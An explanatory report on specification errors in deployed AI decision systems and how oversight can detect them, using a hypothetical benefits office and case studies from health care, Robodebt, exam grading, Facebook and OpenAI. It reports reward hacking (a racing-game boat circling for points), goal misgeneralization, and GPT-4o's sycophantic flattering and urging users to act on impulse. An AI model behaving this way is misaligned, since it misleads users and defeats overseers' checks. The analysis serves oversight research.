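# Detecting and correcting specification errors in deployed AI decision systems

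## What is a specification error, and what must oversight do about it?

An AI decision system is a computer program that takes in the facts of a case and returns either a decision or a score that a person uses to make one. Public offices use these systems to decide who receives a benefit, hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, employers use them to screen applicants, and websites use them to rank what visitors see. Many of these systems contain a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers that a computer fits to past examples in a process called training. The language models behind chatbots are models of this kind that have been fitted to text.

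The intended objective of an AI decision system is the purpose it ought to serve, including ethical limits, whether or not anyone has written it down. The encoded objective is the one its builders gave it, in a form a computer can work on. A specification error is a difference between the two that leads to wrong decisions even when the system works exactly as built.

Specification errors are older than machine learning. The engineering casebook *What Went Wrong?*, in its *Chapter 33. Control*, describes a water supply with an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another source. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up and the alarm stayed silent. The alarm measured pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available. Pressure was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands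 in for the one that matters.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish what a designer wants (the "ideal specification"), what the designer writes into the system (the "design specification") and what the system does in use (the "revealed specification"). The ideal specification is close to the intended objective, but it covers only what the designer wants, and a benefits system is also accountable to the law and to claimants.

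### Where builders encode an objective

The objective is often defined by labels, the answers recorded for past cases in the training data, which the model learns to reproduce. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants' CVs from one to five stars and trained it on the CVs of people it had already hired. According to Rudner and Toner, the company wanted strong candidates but trained the model to favour similarity to past hires, and the model gave lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers noticed the problem after several months. It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice.

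The loss function is the formula that turns a model's mistakes into one number, which training reduces. It sets how much each kind of mistake counts. If all mistakes count equally, stopping a family's rent money is no worse under the formula than overpaying somebody by a few pounds. Systems that learn by taking a sequence of actions have a reward instead, which training increases. Rudner and Toner give the example of a boat in a racing game that earned the most points by circling in a harbour. It repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race.

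People also write objectives by hand. A rule such as "stop payment when the score passes 0.7" encodes an objective, as did the water alarm's setting. For a language model, the objective can be a page of prose that the operator puts before every conversation. If a benefits office tells its chatbot to close enquiries quickly, it has made speed the objective, and the chatbot may steer people away from an appeal that would take weeks but succeed.

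### The perfect-accuracy test

A hypothetical benefits office uses a trained model to decide 10,000 claims a month. It wants to pay only people who are entitled to the money, and all of them. It has no record of who was truly entitled, but it has years of records showing which claims its investigators cut. Its engineers therefore trained the model to predict, from a claim's details, whether an investigator would have cut it. When the model predicts a cut, the office stops the payment.

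The test for a specification error is a thought experiment. Suppose the system achieved its encoded objective with perfect accuracy. Would it still decide wrongly? Here are four old claims that the engineers held back from training in order to check the model:

| Claimant | Investigators' decision (the label) | Model's prediction | Entitled? | Matches the label? | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
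| Warehouse worker who hid a second wage | Cut | Cut | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pensioner with one steady, declared income | Left alone | Leave alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fruit picker with uneven monthly pay, within the yearly limit | Cut | Cut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Landlord who takes undeclared rent in cash | Left alone | Leave alone | No | Yes | No |

The investigators used to treat uneven payslips as a sign of concealment, and they had no way to trace cash. The model has learned to repeat the resulting mistakes. It matches the label in all four cases but the law in only two. The two errors show up only in comparison with the "Entitled?" column, which a caseworker filled in by reopening the files, reading the benefit rules and, for the landlord, obtaining bank statements.

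Let *x* stand for the details of a claim, *C* for "an investigator would cut it" and *N* for "the claimant is not entitled". Training moves the model towards P(*C* | *x*), the probability of a cut given those details, but the office needs P(*N* | *x*). More data and better algorithms reduce the model's error in estimating P(*C* | *x*), but not the difference between P(*C* | *x*) and P(*N* | *x*). Suppose that in one month investigators would cut 800 claims, including 200 from people who are entitled, and leave alone 300 claims from people who are not. A model that matched every one of their decisions would be 100 per cent accurate when measured against those decisions, but would get 500 claims wrong.

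Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, makes this argument about medicine. He holds that the usual practice, which he calls the "label-matching conception" of accuracy, overstates how accurate a model is for the people who must act on it. In his main example, from 1995, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. Their neural network did well (0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A second program, trained on the same data, produced a readable rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, apparently because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. As far as anyone knows, the death records contained no significant errors, and a model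 that predicted recorded deaths perfectly would still have given asthmatics low priority for admission. Doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, and no hospital has records of that.

Tal therefore distinguishes this fault from clerical errors in the data and from labels that misreport what happened. He also treats it as wider than the use of a poor proxy, such as health-care cost for health need, because it can occur even when the label measures the right sort of thing. Both this fault and the use of a poor proxy are specification errors under the definition above.

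This mistake is easy to make, and analysts increasingly hand the coding to language models that make it too. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment, and collected 9,240 responses to prompts that varied in how much of the problem they explained. In the child-welfare task, hotline staff need to know how likely a second referral is if nobody intervenes now. This is E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(0) is the outcome without intervention and *X* is the details of the case. The records also include children whom an investigation may have helped, so code that trains on all of them estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under whatever staff did. One fix is to train only on cases where nobody intervened, which works if the recorded details capture whatever influenced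 both the decision and the outcome, and if such cases exist for every type of child.

Without a hint in the prompt, the five newest models wrote suitable code in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses, 2 per cent of health-care responses and 78 per cent of employment responses. In 57 per cent of the child-welfare responses, the models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not address it in the code. When the prompt described the setting and the use in plain language, the same models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, but scored it with another language model and checked samples by hand. They suspect that the high employment figure reflects a famous dataset. Even so, the increase is large enough to suggest that the newest models mostly had the skill to write suitable code but lacked a statement of the intended objective.

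A better label may not be enough either. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness (2018)* gives the example of a college that treats the future grades of the students it admits as its only aim. Researchers call leaving out the other aims of higher education "omitted payoff bias". Similarly, even if the benefits office finds a perfect measure of entitlement, its system still decides wrongly if it stops payments before giving claimants the chance to reply that they are owed.

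### Faults that resemble a specification error

A claimant whose payments have stopped cannot easily tell which kind of fault is responsible. If the model stops a claim that investigators would have left alone, it has made a prediction error, which a more accurate model would avoid. A software fault, such as a routine that misreads the decimal point in a wage, means that the system does not work as built, and a programmer can fix it without considering the office's purpose. Drift is a change over time in the data or the world that makes a model less accurate. For example, when a large employer switches from monthly to weekly pay, the old payslip patterns no longer hold. Engineers have automatic detectors for such shifts.

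Misuse takes a little more care to distinguish from a specification error, because perfect accuracy would not fix either one. If a housing department uses the office's scores to choose tenants for eviction, it does harm however accurate the scores are. This is misuse rather than a specification error because eviction is outside the system's purpose. If the council then adopts the practice as policy, the system has a new intended objective but still uses the old label, so it now has a specification error.

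A model can also learn a different goal from the one its builders trained it on. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, which was closely correlated with getting the coin during training but not afterwards. The benefits model could fail in a similar way by learning to rely on which team of investigators handled a file, which would predict cuts well until the office reorganised its teams. A system can also have both faults at once, if its objective is flawed and the model learns a goal different from that objective.

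The coin case shows that "perfect accuracy" has to cover the cases a system meets in use as well as those in its training file. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have an idealised version of this test. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* calls an objective "outer aligned" if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is aligned with what humans want. Readers objected that "infinite data" didn't specify which data, and that a model could score perfectly by memorising a finite set of answers. The reply was that the model must give the best possible answer on every input it actually encounters, including in deployment, but that a reward may not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept starts to break down there.

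That admission matters for the benefits office as soon as the law changes. Suppose parliament raises the earnings limit in April, and the model keeps stopping claims that the new law protects. If the encoded objective is "what an investigator would cut today", the model has become less accurate, and this is drift. If it is "what investigators cut in the years on file", the model is as accurate as before, but the intended objective has changed, and this is a specification error. The engineers probably never chose between these readings, so it is more useful to check whether new labels are coming in. If investigators still decide some claims by hand, their new decisions will differ from the model's, measured accuracy will fall, and retraining on those decisions will help. If the model has replaced them, no new decisions are added to the file, accuracy against it stays high, and retraining reproduces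 the old law. In that case, the office should treat the fault as a specification error.

Mistaking a specification error for a weak model wastes effort, because the standard remedy for a weak model is more data of the same kind, which makes a model with a specification error better at the wrong task. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues from health-care examples that racial bias caused by badly measured proxies is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias.

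### Why testing before release misses some of these errors

The usual test compares a model's predictions with labels from the same source as the training data, so any errors in those labels also affect the test. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support (2021)* warns that treating the observed outcome as capturing the whole decision objective produces "deceptively optimistic evaluations". Testers often have no better labels. A court that decides on release before trial may want to predict criminal activity, but nobody can observe all of it, as *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms (2022)* points out. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms (2026)*, if testers treat one reasonable proxy as the truth, the result depends heavily on which proxy they chose, and the test can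 pass an algorithm that is actually good at predicting something impermissible, such as race or gender.

The benefits office could do better by having caseworkers decide a few hundred old claims afresh before release. They would find the fruit picker's case but might well miss the landlord's, because his file shows no problem until someone checks with the bank. Rudner and Toner think policymakers should worry most about slow, subtle errors that become apparent only over long periods or at large scale.

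FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent for design and implementation. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the incident analysis from its 1995 edition unchanged, though HSE considers the findings still valid. The figures don't measure how common specification errors are in AI, but they do show that whatever checks the builders of these systems made did not catch the faulty specifications.

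### What a working oversight mechanism contains

Oversight of a system in use has to supply what the test before release lacked. It starts with a reference standard, a judgement of the right decision made independently of the encoded objective. In the benefits office, two caseworkers might draw 200 claims at random each month and decide them from the law and the best evidence they can get, without seeing the model's prediction. Oversight also needs a way to observe the system, in this case records that tie each claim to its inputs, score and outcome. It needs a trigger fixed in advance, such as five wrongly stopped claims in the 200, because otherwise the office can collect worrying cases without any duty to act on them. Somebody must have the authority to act on the trigger, up to suspending the model even if claims pile up. Finally, oversight needs a remedy, which includes both correcting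 the objective and providing redress by finding and repairing the past decisions that the error made wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) covers much of this ground and gives the human side a clearer structure. Its framework, developed from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, defines human oversight as deliberate, assigned work to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough.

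Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer (the system, its users and the organisation around them) from the oversight layer, which they argue usually needs at least three layers of its own. Real-time oversight halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when the caseworker in the benefits office reverses one stopped payment. Systemic oversight looks at many decisions together, often over days or weeks, and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts; for example, an officer may use complaints to order retraining. These layers are roles, and one person may hold several. Each layer repeatedly monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and it can pass problems it cannot handle alone to another layer.

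According to the framework, overseers can monitor a system only if they have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is feasible at the time. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for oversight without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Their list of interventions ranges from correcting an output to redesigning the system. It doesn't explicitly include reopening past decisions, although "correcting an output" might cover that.

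For detecting specification errors, the framework's weak point is the reference standard. It describes monitoring as comparison with benchmarks such as legal standards or professional norms, but leaves the choice of benchmark to whoever applies it. The worked example on hiring shows how easily that choice can go wrong. An AI system scores recorded job interviews after training on 1,000 earlier applicants, though the example doesn't specify which label it learned from. The hiring manager watches audio quality and transcription errors, a technician watches technical benchmarks and differences between groups, and compliance officers assess the fairness problems that reach them. These checks are useful, and filling in the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. The template also lists the later job performance of the people hired as an outcome of the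 task, but none of the three overseers is assigned to compare it with the scores.

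## How have such errors come to light in systems in use?

Several real systems had the same gap as the hiring example, and outsiders often filled it. The cases below are among the best documented.

### Health-care costs in place of health needs

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

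The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from one year and predicted their total medical costs in the next. Its encoded objective was cost, while its stated goal was to find people with complex health needs. The choice made some sense, since sick people generally cost more to treat and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all enrolled between 2013 and 2015. Unlike most outsiders, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings. The medical records provided a reference standard that did not depend on cost. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the doctor to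 consider the programme for that patient.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the same score, Black patients had more illnesses on average. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a gap of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

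Both results can hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to care such as transport and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately has to reproduce that difference even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

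To gauge the effect of the gap, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A working model would probably achieve less, because it has to predict illness, whereas the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have. The researchers also trained three models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. However, the illness model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 per cent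 of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model.

Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but this barely raised the share of Black patients. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with an expected 18.3 per cent if patients had been picked at random from the same score bands, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The oldest scores in the study date from 2013, so the fault had existed for about six years or more when the study appeared in October 2019. The manufacturer learned of the results only after the researchers had finished. The industry's own testing was unlikely to reveal the fault, because the Society of Actuaries' comparison of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, measured how well they predicted cost.

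The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The plan was to include such improvements in a later version. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, New York officials believed the algorithm in the study was UnitedHealth's Impact Pro, and wrote to the company telling it to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the company defended the product.

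Nobody has measured the harm to patients. The study estimates how many people the algorithm passed over, but not what happened to them afterwards. Obermeyer says in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that he hopes manufacturers will carry out basic audits before their products are used on real patients. Such an audit would have found this fault only if it had measured something other than cost.

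### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, not a trained model. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, describes how the scheme worked. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

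Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000. The scheme spreads this over 26 fortnights and calculates that she failed to declare A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The tax record and the division are correct, but the law required officials to use what people actually earned in each fortnight, and the scheme was meant to recover money that people had really been overpaid. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings, which are unlikely for people outside standard full-time work and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. The fruit picker with uneven pay in the benefits-office example would have been a typical victim.

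In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out the legal risk and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. These details come from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry set up in 2022, whose findings Beach quotes at length.

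Warnings continued after the letters went out. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. As the responsible minister, Bill Shorten later told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions that questioned the legal basis of averaging. Individual claimants had their debts set aside, but the rule kept producing new ones. According to the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the cases would have moved to the tribunal's second tier and become public if the government had appealed. It did not appeal, so they stayed private, and the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as the inquiry put it.

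The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began and about five years after the first legal warning. Claimants filed a class action the same month. By then the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Redress has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The court approved a first settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. The government also agreed not to pursue certain invalid debts and consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The inquiry later uncovered thousands of documents, some of which suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. Two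 claimants tried to reopen the case, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, so some people will have waited more than a decade.

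News reports put the total cost at A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include debts the government cancelled as well as money it paid out, since the unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to A$2.42 billion. If the government refunded everything it had collected, it paid out about A$1.4 billion in cash. The budget package that launched the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry also found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides. The new settlement includes a category for bereaved people who became ill because of such a death.

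Robodebt's encoded objective was wrong from the start. In Beach's view, it was clear by 2017 at the latest that the debts had no proper legal basis, so "error" may be too mild a word for the scheme's later years.

### England's 2020 exam grades

English universities base most of their offers on A-levels, the exams that pupils take at about 18. When the government cancelled the exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, the model used the rankings but not the proposed grades. It gave each school a spread of grades based largely on the school's recent results, adjusted for the year group's earlier exam results, and pupils received these grades in rank order.

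The system's encoded objective was to produce results that resembled those of previous years, both nationally and at each school. Ofqual wanted grades to be comparable from year to year, but pupils also need grades that reflect their own work. Even with a perfect forecast of each school's spread of grades, the system would have marked down an outstanding pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade. Pupils in very small groups kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous, and private schools have more small groups.

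When England released A-level grades assigned by a statistical model in 2020, pupils and schools noticed errors the same day. Pupils could compare their grades with their mock exam results and years of schoolwork, and many lost a university offer that morning. After protests, the government abandoned the model within days, as Scotland had just done with a similar method. Pupils received their teacher's grade, or the model's grade if it was higher.

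The reversal came too late for some pupils to take up their places that autumn, and universities had to find room for others at short notice. The teachers' grades also pushed national results well above those of earlier years, which had been one of the things the original system was meant to prevent.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed ranking to give more weight to posts likely to draw comments, reshares and reactions, a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted people to spend less time scrolling passively and more time connecting with friends and family. But quarrels among strangers also draw comments, so even a system that predicted interactions perfectly would have promoted quarrels too.

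Facebook's own researchers found in company data that the News Feed ranking introduced in 2018 rewarded outrage. They reported this in internal memos, along with evidence that publishers and political parties were shifting towards more negative posts because these spread further. Outsiders learned of the memos only in 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published reports based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied.

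Facebook had by then reduced the weight of some signals for political and health posts. According to the documents, its leadership resisted applying such changes more widely, partly because they worried that people would use the site less. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Even if that is true, the ranking may have made them worse. It is hard to tell whether it did, or to estimate the harm, because there is no comparable version of Facebook that kept the old ranking, and the effects on public debate would not show up in any one user's feed.

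### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

Late in its training, a language model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what followed the update.

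OpenAI's written principles for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Users sometimes prefer sycophantic answers. After an update, one of OpenAI's models flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small group of users receives the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. These tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. A model trained to earn approving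 clicks should do well on a test that counts them, so the test shared part of the reward's fault.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on good quantitative results over these vague impressions. Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake of the episode.

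The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

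How much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the sycophancy remains uncertain. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, a test that would have separated their effects.

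OpenAI published no estimate of the harm, though it acknowledged that many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on the new one's advice.

### Goblins in later models

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to frequently mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. OpenAI traced the fault to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the reward scored answers higher when they mentioned creatures.

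In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked for the word "goblin" to be included. Use of the word had risen by 175 per cent since the launch. The company did not find this alarming and took no action until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a larger increase.

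A second analysis found that "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of those that mentioned goblins. The investigators then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during training, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the "Nerdy" reward gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

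OpenAI had applied the reward only when the "Nerdy" instructions were present, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. This probably happened because developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. The reward had made goblins more common, so some of the reused answers mentioned them, and the model learned to mention them even without the instructions.

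In March 2026, about four months after the first count, OpenAI withdrew the "Nerdy" personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, used the words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid them.

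Whether a stray goblin counts as a wrong decision is debatable, and the episode did OpenAI little harm beyond taking up staff time. But the same mechanism could spread a worse habit, and a subtler one would be harder to find. A word count can reveal goblins because ordinary answers rarely mention them, but excessive agreement has no such marker.

### Fast and slow discovery

| Case | Who noticed first | From first use to a clear warning | From warning to correction |
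|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Outside researchers with access to medical records | About six years, possibly more | New label tested by the time the study appeared |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, then tribunal members | None: the warning came before launch | About five years |
| A-level grades | Pupils and schools | Less than a day | Days |
| Facebook's ranking | The company's own researchers | Uncertain; public after about three years | Partial changes only |
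| GPT-4o update | Expert testers (vaguely), then users and staff | Three days | About two days |
| Goblins | Users and a safety researcher | Uncertain; counted soon after GPT-5.1's launch | About four months to remove the reward, longer for GPT-5.5 |

Errors were found most quickly when the people affected could see the decision and had something to compare it with. A-level pupils could compare their grades with years of marked work. Patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over received no result to dispute and could not know that healthier people had the same score. Only someone who could compare thousands of patients' scores with their medical records could find that fault.

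Errors were also easier to spot when they affected many people at once. A whole year group received its A-level results on one morning, and the GPT-4o update reached all users within two days, so complaints arrived together and were clearly about the same problem. Robodebt letters, by contrast, went out over four years to people who did not know one another, and those who appealed won in private.

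Early warnings did not always lead to prompt correction. Robodebt's lawyers and GPT-4o's testers raised concerns before launch, but both organisations went ahead. OpenAI reversed its decision within days, as it had a previous version ready and little to gain from keeping the new one. The English government could fall back on teachers' grades. Stopping Robodebt, however, meant giving up savings already included in the budget, and Facebook's researchers were proposing changes that might have reduced use of the site. Six cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that what the owner would lose by correcting an error affects how quickly it is corrected at least as much as the strength of the evidence does.

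Judging by these cases, the benefits office would probably be slow to discover its error, because it stops payments one household at a time. The fruit picker may complain, but his letter looks like any other dispute over payslips, and the landlord with undeclared rent has good reason to keep quiet.

These delays are also shorter, on average, than the true ones, because the table can't include errors that nobody has found. Suppose 100 systems, each with one specification error, go into use on the same day, and 50 of the errors are found after one year and the other 50 after ten. Someone who collects the known cases in the third year will find only the first 50, all with a delay of one year, although the average delay for all 100 is five and a half years.

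The known cases are unrepresentative in other ways. Robodebt is well documented because a public inquiry could obtain the government's files, and the Facebook memos became public because an employee copied them. Companies choose which of their own investigations to publish, and a story about goblins is easier to release than one about harm to customers. The health-care study needed a hospital willing to share both scores and records. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the algorithm they examined was typical of its industry, and most of the industry's other algorithms have never been studied in this way.

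## What measurements would reveal a wrong objective, and how soon?

An owner can measure the system while it runs instead of waiting for outside researchers or a public inquiry, but the hard part is choosing what to measure. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes one view of monitoring, which is to repeat the original validation over time to see whether performance has fallen. The benefits office's model could pass such checks for years because it was already wrong when it passed the original validation.

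### Monitoring without new labels

Measuring accuracy normally takes fresh labels, which can be expensive or arrive late. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M that needs only the new inputs. It relies on the fact that many models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models mostly give the same answers on new cases that resemble the old ones. If they start to disagree, the training data no longer determine the answer, and the deployed model's answer may be only a guess.

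In the first of D3M's three stages, engineers train a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible answers for each case, with probabilities, instead of a single answer. Drawing from that range gives many slightly different versions of the model. The actual decisions are based on the average of these versions.

In the second stage, the engineers find out how much disagreement is normal. They take cases that they held back from training and draw many batches from them, say of 50 claims each. For each batch they count how often each version departs from the average model, and keep the figure for the version that departs most:

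φ = max over *k* of (1/*m*) Σ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}

Here *m* is the number of claims in the batch, ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is version *k*'s answer on claim *i*, ȳᵢ is the average model's answer, and 1{…} is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match.

In the third stage, while the system is in use, the monitor computes φ for a batch of new claims and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90 per cent of the values from the second stage. For example, if the most contrary version departed on 6 claims or fewer in 90 per cent of the old batches, a new batch with 11 departures would trigger an alarm.

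Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which a change in the data is known to make models less accurate. With batches of 50, it detected the change in 69 per cent of trials on heart-disease records, 74 per cent on everyday photographs and 99 per cent on slides of lymph-node tissue. With batches of 10, the figures were 38, 40 and 89 per cent. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop.

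D3M is unlikely to detect the benefits office's error. Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss objectives that were wrong from the start, but this conclusion follows from their definitions. They count a prediction as an error when it differs from the "ground truth" that produced the training labels, and their proof that disagreement tracks error assumes that this ground truth stays the same after release. In the benefits office, the ground truth is what an investigator would have cut. Every version of the model learned from investigators' decisions, so nearly every version stops the fruit picker's payments, and there is little disagreement to detect.

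The formula for φ doesn't include entitlement, so φ would be the same whether the office decided 500 claims wrongly each month or none. As long as new claims look like old ones, D3M raises alarms at the false-alarm rate the engineers chose. It would also miss the new earnings limit in April, because the limit changes the right answers but not the claims.

D3M might still help by accident. If a new farm brings hundreds of seasonal workers into the district and their payslips are unlike anything in the training data, D3M could raise an alarm, and someone checking the files could then find the wrongful stops. The office has good reason to run this kind of monitor to catch drift, but it should not treat the monitor as a check on the objective.

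### Evidence from outside the label

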